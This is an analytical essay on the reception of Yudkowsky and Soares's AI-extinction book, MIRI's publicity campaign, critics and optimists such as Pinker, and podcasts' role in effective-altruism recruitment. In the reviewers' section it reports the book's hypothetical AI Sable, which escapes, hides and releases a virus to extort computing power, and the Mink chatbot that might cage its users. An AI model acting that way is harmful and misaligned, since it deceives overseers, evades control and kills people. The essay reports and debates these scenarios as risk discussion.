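*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Engineers make a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves as they want, rather than by writing its goals line by line. They understand little of what results, so Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". Evolution similarly selected humans for having children, but they came to want many other things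 and invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a powerful AI would probably also want something its makers had not intended. Almost any goal would give it a reason to gain power and remove people who might interfere, and its makers would have no second chance if they got its goals wrong.

Scott Alexander's *Book Review* describes an example from the new book in which a company trains a chatbot called Mink to keep its users talking. Once Mink is superintelligent, it might cage people and make them chat all day. Or it might prefer artificial conversation partners, much as some people prefer cartoon characters to real lovers, and then it would have no use for humans. The example is meant to show that nobody could guess the result from the training target.

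Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty to halt progress in AI. Anyone with more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, which would cost over $200,000, would have to accept monitoring, and governments would bomb illegal data centres as a last resort. Bostrom and Russell had mostly asked researchers to solve the problem of controlling AI, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that researchers can solve it in time, so they need the public and governments to act.

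### MIRI's campaign

The campaign began in May 2025, four months before publication. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares asked readers of LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had founded, to order early. The publisher had told him that 10,000 advance orders would give the book a good chance of reaching the bestseller list and that 20,000 "would be a big deal". Orders before the print runs in mid-June and mid-July would help most.

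Several readers thought the cover looked cheap, one had assumed the book was self-published, and a former graphic designer posted alternatives. In a newsletter item titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI invited supporters to compete to design advertisements and offered buyers two online events, including a conversation between Soares and the blogger Tim Urban on 10 August. A forum member, citing a question-and-answer session, put advance orders at about 5,000 at one point before publication. In a discussion titled *What are we doing about the MIRI book inbound?*, someone reported ordering 50 copies for a venue called Mox and planning a signing with Soares.

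Little, Brown published the book in the United States on 16 September. MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* urged supporters to buy copies that week, perhaps as Christmas presents. MIRI published discussion questions for reading groups and offered to help them find facilitators and perhaps free copies. It had hired a publicist, and its staff had spent 18 months on the project, mostly out of public view.

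MIRI also collected endorsements from people who seldom agree with one another, including the actor Stephen Fry, the former White House official Fiona Hill, the economist Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Some endorsed the book without committing themselves to the title's claim that everyone will die. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio praised "a thought-provoking scenario", and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, recommended the book for understanding why many people consider superintelligence uniquely risky.

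The book entered *The New York Times*' bestseller lists at number seven for combined print and e-book non-fiction and number eight for hardcover non-fiction. MIRI (2026) told its supporters that without them "we might never have gotten on" the list, and asked them to do the same for a documentary about AI. Because the ranking depended on supporters' advance orders, it is weaker evidence of wide interest. Other signs of interest are harder for supporters to organise. *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* put the book among the best of 2025, and by March 2026 it was out in Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian, with several more translations due.

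There seems to be no reliable public figure for total sales. MIRI (2025) reported that the costs of producing and promoting the book had "far exceeded any income". MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in total that year, but did not say how much of this went on the book.

Donations later brought in much more. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), its December appeal raised $3.4 million, including a matching grant, against a target of $6 million. Early in 2026, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor $2.9 million. About 195 of the 350 donors to the appeal were new. The book may have attracted some of them, but MIRI had not held a fundraiser for six years, so it would probably have found new donors anyway.

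### Blunt or moderate?

Soares thought many people who feared AI kept quiet because they worried about sounding alarmist. He hoped a blunt book would break this "logjam" by making it respectable to talk about extinction. The announcement *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives his view some support, since its author had expected far fewer people to endorse a book with that title.

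Alexander belongs to the moderate camp. He says its members put the chance of catastrophe at perhaps 5 to 30% and want AI companies to be honest and open while researchers study how their systems work. They think a cautious tone keeps them on good terms with governments, universities and industry. MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested phrases, and Alexander guesses that it puts the chance of catastrophe at 95 to 99%. He notices that each side sincerely believes its message and also thinks it is the better publicity, which is a good reason to be suspicious of both.

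MacAskill had done the opposite by defining longtermism mildly, partly to avoid resembling Marxism and fascism. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites communism, fascism and the abolition of slavery as evidence that extreme demands can succeed. He thinks some people should ask for a ban and others for smaller measures, depending on what each believes would work.

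The dispute is therefore partly about AI rather than language. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a modest safety law has a 50% chance of passing and a worldwide ban has a 2% chance. If the law would lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points and the ban by fifty, campaigning for the law would lower the risk by five points on average and campaigning for the ban by one. But if the law would lower the risk by only a tenth of a point, campaigning for it would lower the risk by 0.05 points on average, less than campaigning for the ban. MIRI believes something like the second case. A moderate who shared its view of the danger might well adopt its language.

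Message tests could settle the question about language, but MIRI does not seem to have relied on them much. In December 2025 it was still looking for someone to measure which arguments worked. Its evidence of success came mostly from its own conversations, in which strangers, friends and politicians seemed more receptive than a year earlier. AI had also become more capable and familiar during that year, so people might have grown more worried even without the book.

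A useful test would give randomly chosen people the same chapter with either a blunt or a moderate conclusion, and question them again some weeks later. The questions would have to cover priorities as well as beliefs, because Coleman and colleagues found that one can change without the other. The test would not measure whether a blunt title leads more people to pick up the book.

### What the reviewers thought

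Opinion of the book was sharply divided. The Spectator called it a blend of "third-rate sci-fi, low-grade tech analysis and bad geopolitical assessment". The *Book Review* in Transformer, a publication about AI, said it should be a wake-up call but described it as a chore to read. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* argued that the only important question was whether the book's central claim is true.

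Alexander thought the book impressive and would recommend it to ordinary readers, but he disliked the story in its middle section. An AI called Sable becomes much more capable during a 16-hour run, thanks to a fictional new technique. It escapes, hides, and releases a virus that gives people cancer, so that humanity will give it enormous computing power to find cures. Alexander complained that this technique conveniently produces the sudden jump in capability that moderates doubt. He also thought the plot was needlessly complicated, since companies would probably hand control of the economy to AI without a plague. He was sure that governments could enforce a ban if they agreed on one, and wanted to hear more about how to get them to agree.

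The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a story with many unlikely steps is very unlikely as a whole, much as Fodor had argued against Ord. Mowshowitz replied that Sable has backup plans. If a plan has five steps that each have a 50% chance of working, the whole plan has a 3% chance. With three independent attempts at each step, the chance rises to 51%. But the attempts would not be independent if a failed one alerted people to the danger.

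Collier's review caused the longest argument. She accepted that superintelligent AI could be catastrophic, but thought the authors had hardly changed their views since 2008, although the technology had changed completely. Her main complaint was that their case depended on AI improving very suddenly, an assumption she thought they barely defended. If progress is gradual, she argued, people can study weaker systems, make mistakes and learn from them.

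Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's argument does not depend on a sudden jump in AI capability. He said the authors deliberately wrote a story in which the AI can't improve itself much until it has already won. He argued that gradual progress would let people practice on weaker systems, but they would still have only one attempt at a system strong enough to take over the world. He compared this to deflecting an asteroid, where experience with spacecraft helps but there is no second chance after a miss.

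In the comments, Collier conceded that she had made the book's position sound more extreme than it was. She still thought that Sable, which "quite literally wakes up overnight", differs radically from earlier systems. She also doubted that an AI could engineer a virus through cleverness alone, because biologists had told her it would need many slow experiments. Her main point was that the book had promised to show that everyone *will* die. She would have agreed with a book arguing that the chance is unacceptably high.

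That concession leaves surprisingly little disagreement about whether to worry. Harms is more optimistic than Yudkowsky. But the reviewers' doubts matter for the ban, because it is much easier to justify stopping AI research if nothing else can work. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, the title of a review by Kraus (2025) for the legal site Lawfare, describes the dispute similarly. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, goes further by accusing Yudkowsky's side in its title of making claims that no evidence could refute.

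### Does talk of extinction sell AI?

In September 2026 a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post attracted enormous attention. A British paperback of Yudkowsky and Soares's book was due that month, and the journalist Garrison Lovely had a new book out, *Obsolete* (2026). *Obsolete* treats the threats to people's jobs and lives as parts of one problem, the companies' race to replace human beings. Its endorsers include Luke Kemp, who had criticised MacAskill on climate change, and the left-wing broadcaster Krystal Ball.

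The renewed alarm also revived an old suspicion that such warnings help sell AI. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, an article for *Fortune*, Serazio (2026) argues that warnings of extinction help AI companies by making their products seem immensely powerful, and therefore capable of routine work such as answering emails. Investors have put in hundreds of billions of dollars. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect*, the science writer Philip Ball similarly calls the extinction story one "imposed by the AI industry itself". He objects that journalists treat the people who build AI as the best judges of its dangers.

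Coxon had denied in advance that his warning was "a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that a danger can be real and still help to sell the product. That is true, but it means that the sales pitch is no evidence against the danger. Serazio's study of more than seventy AI commercials found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, which suggests that companies don't expect warnings of extinction to win over ordinary customers, though investors might react differently.

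The charge fits company executives better than it fits the books. Bostrom was a university philosopher when he wrote *Superintelligence*, before OpenAI existed. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the companies' main line of research, and Kemp recommends *Obsolete* partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "would hate it". MIRI does have an interest in alarm, because it raises money by warning people, but that differs from an interest in selling AI.

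Even so, the warnings have helped the industry by attracting people who wanted to build the technology. Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to their first funder. Altman has said Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others in December 2015, sixteen months after telling his followers to read *Superintelligence*.

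## What do popular optimists answer?

Writers who warn about extinction compete for readers with optimists, who collect evidence that life has been getting better. The best-known optimists are Julian Simon, Matt Ridley, Hans Rosling and Steven Pinker. They have good evidence on poverty and health and a fair case about raw materials, but their evidence is much weaker on disasters that have never happened.

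### Simon and the price of metals

In *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), the economist Julian Simon argued that shortages tend to resolve themselves. When people use more of a metal, its price rises. The higher price encourages mining companies to look for new deposits, manufacturers to use less, and inventors to find a substitute. Simon wrote that such responses eventually "leave us better off than before the problem arose" (quoted in Pooley and Tupy, 2018). On this view, people are the most important resource because they think of the solutions.

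The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to bring worsening shortages. In 1980 he and Simon bet on the price of five metals: copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Ehrlich notionally bought $200 worth of each, or $1,000 in all. If the bundle's inflation-adjusted price had risen by 1990, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if it had fallen, Ehrlich would pay Simon. The world's population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but the bundle lost more than half its value, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

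Simon was lucky with the dates of his bet. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, followed the same metals from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most such bets, by a wide margin. This doesn't show that metals became scarcer, because a few steep price falls can outweigh many small rises. If prices rose by 10% in each of seven decades and halved in each of three others, Ehrlich would win seven bets out of ten, but the metals would end up at about a quarter of their starting price. Emmett and Grabowski, in *Better lucky than good*, think Simon took a needless risk by betting on so few materials, since a larger basket would have followed the general trend more closely.

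In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a long list of new bets, and he refused them all. According to Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, he objected that they weren't really about human well-being. He compared himself to someone who predicts better performances at the next Olympics, while his opponents would rather bet on the state of the track. The distinction is reasonable, though bad enough conditions do eventually reduce well-being.

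Simon's argument works best for things that somebody owns and sells. A copper shortage raises the price of copper, but no price goes up when the ozone layer thins or a laboratory makes a dangerous virus. He also allowed for a period of adjustment after each shortage, but a species can't adjust after it has died out.

### Ridley and Rosling on poverty and child deaths

In *The Rational Optimist* (2010), the science writer Matt Ridley credited trade with most of human progress, because people who exchange goods can specialise and pick up one another's ideas. He reported that between 1955 and 2005 the average person's real income nearly tripled, life expectancy rose by a third, and the share of children who died fell by two-thirds. Ridley had also seen first-hand that years of growth can hide risk, as chairman of Northern Rock, a British bank that grew until 2007, when its customers queued in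 the street to withdraw their money.

Hans Rosling, a Swedish doctor, wanted to know how much of this progress the public had noticed. For *Factfulness* (2018), he and his co-authors, Ola Rosling and Anna Rosling Rönnlund, asked nearly 12,000 people in 14 countries twelve multiple-choice questions. Each question had three options, so guessing at random would get about four right, but the average score was two. Only 7% of respondents knew that the share of humanity in extreme poverty had almost halved in twenty years.

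Pinker (2019), in *Enlightenment Wars*, cites Rosling as evidence that people deny progress out of ignorance rather than pessimism. But people who didn't know the answers would have scored four by guessing. A score of two suggests that many of them held wrong beliefs, usually ones that were too gloomy. Pinker largely blames the news, which reports wars and epidemics but seldom slow improvements. By his figures, a billion people left extreme poverty in 25 years, or about 110,000 a day, but no newspaper reported this as a daily headline.

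Most of Rosling's survey questions had encouraging correct answers, so the survey could hardly show where people are too complacent. He also did not think progress had made the world safe. *Factfulness* lists five global risks that worried him, the first of which is a pandemic.

### Pinker on false alarms

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2018) made the case for progress at much greater length, with graphs of wealth, health, crime, war and happiness. Bill Gates called it his favourite book of all time. The philosopher John Gray called it "a feeble sermon for rattled liberals".

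In a chapter on existential threats, Pinker accepts that climate change and nuclear war are serious and unsolved, but he wants people to treat them as problems rather than as approaching apocalypses. He also thinks that adding more exotic dangers, such as hostile AI, takes attention away from those two.

Pinker points out that predictions of doom have often been wrong. The political scientist John Mueller has collected more than seventy false predictions, with deadlines spread over several decades, and Pinker concludes that forecasters are biased towards scaring people. They may well be, but the failed predictions are not separate tests, because if seventy people predict a nuclear war and none happens, that single outcome makes them all wrong. Even at a risk of 1% a year, the world would have had a 48% chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 73 years to 2018.

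Pinker's longest example is the Y2K bug. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so experts feared the programs would mistake 2000 for 1900 and crash on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent about $100 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong. The programmers took the credit, but he notes that many countries and small businesses had made no preparations and had no problems either.

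Émile Torres, who then wrote as Phil Torres and worked on existential risk, went through part of the chapter line by line in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*. Torres found that Pinker's source for Y2K was more balanced than Pinker was. The source reported a Senate finding that government and industry had averted a crisis, although they might have overspent by 30%. Pinker's comparison with unprepared countries and businesses is still good evidence, unless they also relied less on old software.

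Pinker adds that false alarms can be catastrophic. Fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped to justify the invasion of 2003. Torres replies that some alarms were justified, including the warnings about Nazi Germany and the ozone layer. The ozone example is awkward for Pinker because he lists the ozone hole among the problems the world has dealt with, and governments dealt with it because scientists had raised the alarm.

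Torres also accused Pinker of quoting people out of context. Pinker had quoted the political economist Eric Zencey on the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking". Zencey told Torres that the words were accurate, but that people used them to suggest he did not believe in an ecological apocalypse, when in fact he believed in one. Pinker answered in an email, which the biologist Jerry Coyne published on Why Evolution Is True as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). He wrote that he had borrowed an apt saying and had never claimed that Zencey agreed with him. That is a fair defence, though many readers would probably have assumed that Zencey agreed. Pinker also suggested that Torres was protecting a career built on the threat from AI, which answers none of the criticisms.

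Torres's best point was that Pinker wrongly presents the dispute as one between optimists and pessimists. Many people who worry about extinction accept his graphs and hope for far more progress than he does, including the end of disease and the settlement of other planets. They think technology can improve most people's lives while making extinction more likely.

### Do warnings make people give up?

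Pinker worries most about fatalism, because people who believe that humanity is finished have no reason to make sacrifices for it. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looks grim and people should concentrate on looking after themselves and their families.

Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who ran the survey, found even more support for the opposite response. Nearly 80% of all respondents agreed that people need to transform their way of life to create a better future, while about half agreed with the fatalistic statement, so at least a quarter must have agreed with both. The survey can't show whether warnings caused either attitude.

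Experiments give Pinker only partial support. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on frightening messages, many of them about health. On average, the messages moved people's attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction, and they worked better when they also told people what to do. The team found no circumstances in which the messages backfired. These results may not apply to existential risk, however, because an ordinary reader can't prevent a nuclear war the way a smoker can decide to stop smoking.

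Climate change is a closer comparison. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven short interventions on almost 60,000 people in 63 countries. Frightening information increased people's willingness to share a climate message the most, by 12%. But none of the eleven increased the effort people put into a dull task that paid for real trees, and several reduced it. Fear may therefore draw attention to a problem more than it prompts people to act, at least when they are exposed to it for only a few minutes.

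In *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker recommends "conditional optimism" about climate change, the view that people can solve the problem if they keep up the efforts that solved earlier ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson liked the book but doubted that an attitude's usefulness makes it true. In *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, he compares conditional optimism to a placebo, which is hard to believe in once you know what it is. Pinker concedes that people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real.

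### Is the decline of war real?

In an earlier book, *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker argued that nearly every kind of violence, including war, has declined. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, replied that the figures cannot support the claim about war.

No single murderer can noticeably change a large country's yearly total, so a long fall in the murder rate is good evidence that the country has become safer. But deaths in war are fat-tailed, which means a few enormous events account for most of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that small wars kill 10,000 people a year in 99 years out of every 100, and a great war kills 100 million in the remaining year. The great war causes 99% of the deaths. If the small wars become half as deadly, a graph of ordinary years will show deaths falling by half, but the long-run average will fall by only about half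 of 1%.

Taleb and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo studied two thousand years of wars and found that the deadliest ones are, on average, more than a century apart. They concluded that the quiet decades since 1945 are not evidence of a trend toward peace. Aaron Clauset (2018) reached a similar result for wars between states since 1823. He calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it clearly differed from the earlier pattern.

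Pinker answered that he had described the past and never promised that it would continue. Passages that Torres quotes from *Better Angels* do warn readers about fat tails, so Pinker and Taleb agree that a terrible war remains possible. They disagree about what to conclude from not knowing how likely one is. In an essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker writes that data on the most extreme events are too scattered for mathematics to help, and that any stated probability really measures the forecaster's confidence. He uses this argument against alarming estimates, but it applies equally to reassuring ones.

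### What survivors cannot observe

Torres quotes the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who calls it a fallacy to stop worrying about existential disasters because none has happened in the last thousand or million years. Unlike wars and plagues, human extinction would leave nobody to look back on it. Anyone able to check will find that their species has survived so far, however dangerous its past was.

Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose there were 100 safe planets, where civilisation has a 1% chance of dying out each century, and 100 dangerous ones, where the chance is 50%. After one century, 99 of the safe planets and 50 of the dangerous ones would still have people on them. Somebody living on one of these planets, without knowing which kind, might raise their estimate of the chance that it is safe from 50% to 66%. After ten centuries, almost all the surviving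 planets would be safe ones. A long record without extinction therefore seems to be strong evidence of safety, and a short one only weak evidence. Some philosophers reject even this inference, because survivors were bound to find that their civilisation had not died out.

On either view, eighty years with nuclear weapons is too short a record to be very reassuring. For natural risks, Ord avoided much of this problem by checking how long other species had lasted. The problem also doesn't arise for disasters that leave survivors. If a nuclear war had killed a tenth of humanity in 1975, the survivors would know about it, so the absence of such a war is ordinary evidence, though only a few decades' worth.

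### Engineered germs and AI

Pinker doubts that terrorists could make a germ that threatens civilisation, and he bet against Rees on a similar question. He wrote that perfecting such a germ would take "Nazi-like experiments on living humans". *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the Canadian team that rebuilt the horsepox virus for $100,000. Someone who copies a natural virus can skip the experiments, because its effects are already known. But smallpox, the obvious virus to copy, killed about 30% of the people who caught it. A germ that kills nearly everyone would have to be designed, so Pinker's objection still applies to it.

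On AI, Pinker argues that an intelligent machine would not necessarily want power. Humans evolved to want it, whereas engineers can choose what a machine is for. He also thinks such a machine would not wreck the world by taking an order too literally, because understanding what people mean is part of being intelligent. Aaronson considered AI less urgent than other threats, but he found both arguments weak. Clever people have often pursued terrible or senseless goals, and engineers with good motives built nuclear weapons. Bostrom's argument also does not depend on a machine wanting power for its own sake, since it could seek resources for almost any purpose.

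Pinker also underestimated the technology. In 2019 he wrote that translation networks could not answer questions about the sentences they translated, and that many experts thought such methods had reached their limits. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) collects several of Pinker's later forecasts, including his 2023 doubt that chatbots would "improve exponentially". Alexander points out that an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. If failed predictions count against prophets of doom, these should count against Pinker. They make it harder to dismiss the danger as remote, though they do not refute his argument about motives.

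Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate that September. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He agreed that AI has real dangers but considered most of the extinction scenarios preposterous. In November he returned to the subject in a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). There he made fun of *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote, and remarked that its most likely year was only six weeks away, although the AI in the story does not kill everyone until 2030.

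### Optimist books since 2025

In *Abundance*, the best-known optimist book of 2025, the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that well-meant rules stop Americans from building enough homes and clean energy. The book is hardly about extinction. It became a bestseller and started a long argument among Democrats, some of whom thought it gave too little attention to the power of large companies. In *Clearing the Air*, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie answers fifty common questions about climate change and is hopeful about most of the solutions. All three writers are close to Pinker's conditional optimism, since they expect progress only if people change what they are doing.

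Pinker's 2025 book, *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*, is about common knowledge rather than progress, but interviewers still asked him about the state of the world. In McRedmond's (2025) *New Statesman* profile, *How the world left Steven Pinker behind*, he was keen to stress that the world is not sliding back into the dark ages.

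## Did podcasts recruit more people than books?

Podcasts seem to have introduced about as many people to effective altruism as books have, and about half of the people who came through podcasts credit one host, Sam Harris. The evidence comes mostly from surveys of people who joined the movement, so it is a poor guide to how many listeners came to worry about human extinction.

### Why long interviews suit the subject

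Someone who hears about existential risk for the first time usually has several objections. A newspaper article has room to answer one or two. In a two-hour interview the guest can answer many more, and a good host raises them about when a listener would. People can also listen while they drive or cook, so a long interview is easier to fit into their day than a long book.

People usually buy a book because of its subject, so self-selection makes a book's effect on recruitment hard to judge. Regular podcast listeners choose a host instead, and may hear about engineered pandemics only because someone they follow for politics or meditation interviews a guest about them. They may also hear about the subject more than once. Sam Harris's podcast *Making Sense* has had Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, Eliezer Yudkowsky and William MacAskill as guests, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on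 Harris.

| Programme | Began | Host | Link to existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Making Sense* | 2013 | Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and author | Repeated interviews with the main authors |
| *The Tim Ferriss Show* | 2014 | Tim Ferriss, a writer on self-improvement | Interviews with MacAskill |
| *The Ezra Klein Show* | 2016 | Ezra Klein, a journalist | Interviews with MacAskill and Yudkowsky |
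| *The 80,000 Hours Podcast* | 2017 | Robert Wiblin and colleagues | One of its main subjects |
| *The End of the World with Josh Clark* | 2018 | Josh Clark, of *Stuff You Should Know* | The subject of all ten episodes |
| *Dwarkesh Podcast* | 2020 | Dwarkesh Patel | Long interviews about AI |

Outsiders can check few audience figures for these programmes, and a download doesn't show that anybody listened. What listeners did afterwards is better evidence.

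The 80,000 Hours Podcast belongs to a careers charity that MacAskill co-founded. In one transcript, Wiblin introduces it as a source of "unusually in-depth conversations about the world's most pressing problems". It probably does more for people who are already interested than to recruit new people. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* asked effective altruists how they had first heard of the movement. Among those who explained which podcast had introduced them, 1% mentioned the 80,000 Hours Podcast and 59% mentioned Harris. People who credited the charity itself also seldom mentioned its podcast.

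### Harris's interviews with MacAskill

Harris first interviewed MacAskill in 2016, when MacAskill was promoting *Doing Good Better*, his book about choosing charities and careers. The conversation persuaded Harris to give money every month for malaria nets. He took Giving What We Can's 10% pledge in September 2020, according to the University of Oxford (2022). He recorded a second conversation with MacAskill as a set of lessons for his meditation app, but released it free on his podcast at the end of that year.

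They began with reasons that rich people give for not donating, such as having earned their wealth. MacAskill replied that where people are born predicts most of their income. He then used Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond, whom a passer-by should save even if it ruins a good suit. But he preferred to describe giving as an opportunity. Someone who rescued a child from a burning building would remember it all their life, and a donor who chooses charities well can do as much good every year.

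MacAskill said that the best charities do hundreds or thousands of times as much good as typical ones. His example of a bad project was the PlayPump, a roundabout that pumped water while African children played on it. A journalist worked out that the children would have to play 25 hours a day to supply a village.

Harris said he had once thought the movement was only about helping the world's poorest people. MacAskill told him that its most committed members now focused more on future generations, and mentioned AI and engineered pandemics. They discussed this only briefly and spent most of the rest of the conversation on giving and careers.

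*The most successful EA podcast of all time*, a forum post by someone whose job was to help people join the movement, describes what followed. Giving What We Can estimated that the two interviews had helped persuade more than 600 people to take the pledge and about 600 more to sign up for a temporary version. The estimate involves a good deal of extrapolation:

- About 800 people said on a sign-up form that a podcast had led them there. Only 123 of them said which one, and 107 of those named Harris.
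- Applying the same 87% to the 700 or so who did not name a podcast adds about 600 people.
- Another 500 or so had mentioned Harris on an older form that did not list podcasts as an option.

These add up to about 1,200, roughly the total of full and temporary pledges. If only 60% of the people who did not name a podcast had come through Harris, the total would be closer to 1,000. The average person ticked 1.8 sources, so some of them might have pledged even if they had not heard him.

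Tim Ferriss, who also interviewed MacAskill, had a larger audience than Harris, but only eight people named his programme. Part of the gap arose because the charity did not ask the question until more than a year after that episode. The forum post also credits Harris's example. Harris carried no advertising, had taken the pledge himself and spent several minutes explaining why. Ferriss ran about five minutes of advertisements in each episode, and his notes on the interview listed Giving What We Can as the 23rd link. A host's personal endorsement probably matters more than audience size, at least for a decision as costly as giving away a tenth of one's income.

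### The 2026 figures

In March 2026 MacAskill told Harris that the podcast's followers had taken 1,200 of the 10% pledges and that more than $30 million had gone to charity as a result (Making Sense's *EA, AI, and the End of Work* (2026)). The first figure equals the earlier total of full and temporary pledges, so he may have been counting both kinds. But the number of full pledges could have doubled by then. Giving What We Can had about 5,000 members at the end of 2020, and the podcast Clearer Thinking reports that it has since reached 10,000. In that case, Harris's listeners would be about 12% of the total at both dates.

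The second figure is equivalent to $25,000 per pledge, or about four years of giving for someone who earns $62,500 a year. That is plausible for people who keep their pledge. But only about 30% of pledgers still record donations on the charity's platform five years after they start, although others may give without recording it. The $30 million is therefore probably an estimate rather than a total of recorded donations.

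Most of this money may have gone to causes other than preventing extinction. MacAskill said in the same interview that most of the money the movement directs still goes to global health. At his figure of about $5,000 per life, $30 million would save 6,000 lives if it all went to the best health charities. That would be a remarkable result for a few podcast episodes, but it would come from health work such as distributing malaria nets rather than from preventing extinction.

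### What effective altruists remember

The most detailed evidence on podcasts and books comes from the 2024 Effective Altruism Survey. Respondents chose from a list how they had first heard of effective altruism, and many added details in their own words. Personal contacts were the most common answer (17.9%), followed by 80,000 Hours (15.8%). Books, articles and blog posts, which shared a single category, accounted for 12.7%.

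Podcasts accounted for 136 people, and 111 specifically mentioned a book. The table converts the published percentages for the most popular titles into numbers of people.

| Title | Type | People who named it |
|---|---|---|
| *Making Sense* | Podcast | 69 |
| *Doing Good Better* | Book by William MacAskill | 33 |
| *The Life You Can Save* | Book by Peter Singer | 23 |
| *The Tim Ferriss Show* | Podcast | 12 |
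| *The Most Good You Can Do* | Book by Peter Singer | 10 |
| *Rationally Speaking* | Podcast | 10 |
| *The Ezra Klein Show* | Podcast | 7 |
| *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | Free online novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 5 |

*Making Sense* accounted for 50.7% of the podcast answers, and *Doing Good Better* accounted for 29.7% of the book answers. The longtermist bestsellers *The Precipice* and *What We Owe the Future* were not among the most cited books, so each can have had no more than about five mentions, the number for Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. *The New Yorker*'s profile of MacAskill, part of the 2022 media tour, had three mentions, as did articles about FTX and Sam Bankman-Fried.

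The lead of 136 to 111 is too small to mean much. Some people who chose the category for books, articles and blog posts gave no details, so the true number for books is probably higher. The number for podcasts may also be too low, because listeners to the 80,000 Hours Podcast could have chosen "80,000 Hours" instead.

Books did better on a second question, which asked what had been important in getting people involved. Among highly engaged respondents, 36.1% chose a book and 22.8% a podcast. Among the less engaged, the figures were 18.3% and 16.5%. Podcasts may be a good way to hear about the movement but do less than books to keep people in it. However, committed people also read more of the movement's books, so the commitment may sometimes have come before the reading.

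Podcasts had their best year for recruitment in 2020. In Moss, Schmiess and Reinstein's *EA Survey 2020*, podcasts had introduced about 7% of the 1,912 respondents, but 15.2% of those who got involved that year. Harris accounted for 59% of the podcast answers from that newest group, and for 62.6% of the podcasts people named in the 2022 survey. About 87% of his listeners were men, and their average age was 31. By 2024, podcasts mattered less to the newest members than to people who had joined between 2015 and 2022. Almost a quarter of the newest members had come through 80,000 Hours, and about 9% through a book, article or blog post.

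### Why the surveys cannot settle the question

People who have left the movement seldom answer its surveys, so the results favour whatever recruited people most recently. Suppose a book introduced 300 people in 2015 and 60% of them had left by 2020. Only 120 would remain to mention it, and a podcast that introduced 150 people in 2020 would seem more influential despite introducing half as many. In the comments on *EA Survey 2020*, one of the researchers also noted signs that people who joined through podcasts between about 2014 and 2017 were dropping out faster than those who joined through friends.

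The way people found the survey may also have biased the results. In 2020 the charity 80,000 Hours used its podcast's show notes to ask listeners to fill in the survey, and a quarter of all respondents arrived through the charity's links. Excluding those respondents lowers the share who first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours from 12.8% to about 8%. This overcorrects, because people who became interested through the charity are also likely to follow its links, but it gives an idea of how large the bias could be.

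People also sometimes misremember how they first heard of effective altruism. In the 2018 survey, six people said they had first heard of it in 2009 or 2010 from 80,000 Hours, which did not exist yet. Many people hear about an idea several times before it interests them, and may better remember the time it persuaded them than the first time they heard it.

All of these surveys measure how people joined effective altruism, not whether they worry about existential risk. A listener who came away from Josh Clark's series afraid of engineered viruses, but never heard of effective altruism, would not appear in them. The leading books in the 2024 survey are mostly about charity and poverty, but they may have led some readers to existential risk indirectly. Earlier research found that about 60% of the movement's longtermists had started with a different cause.

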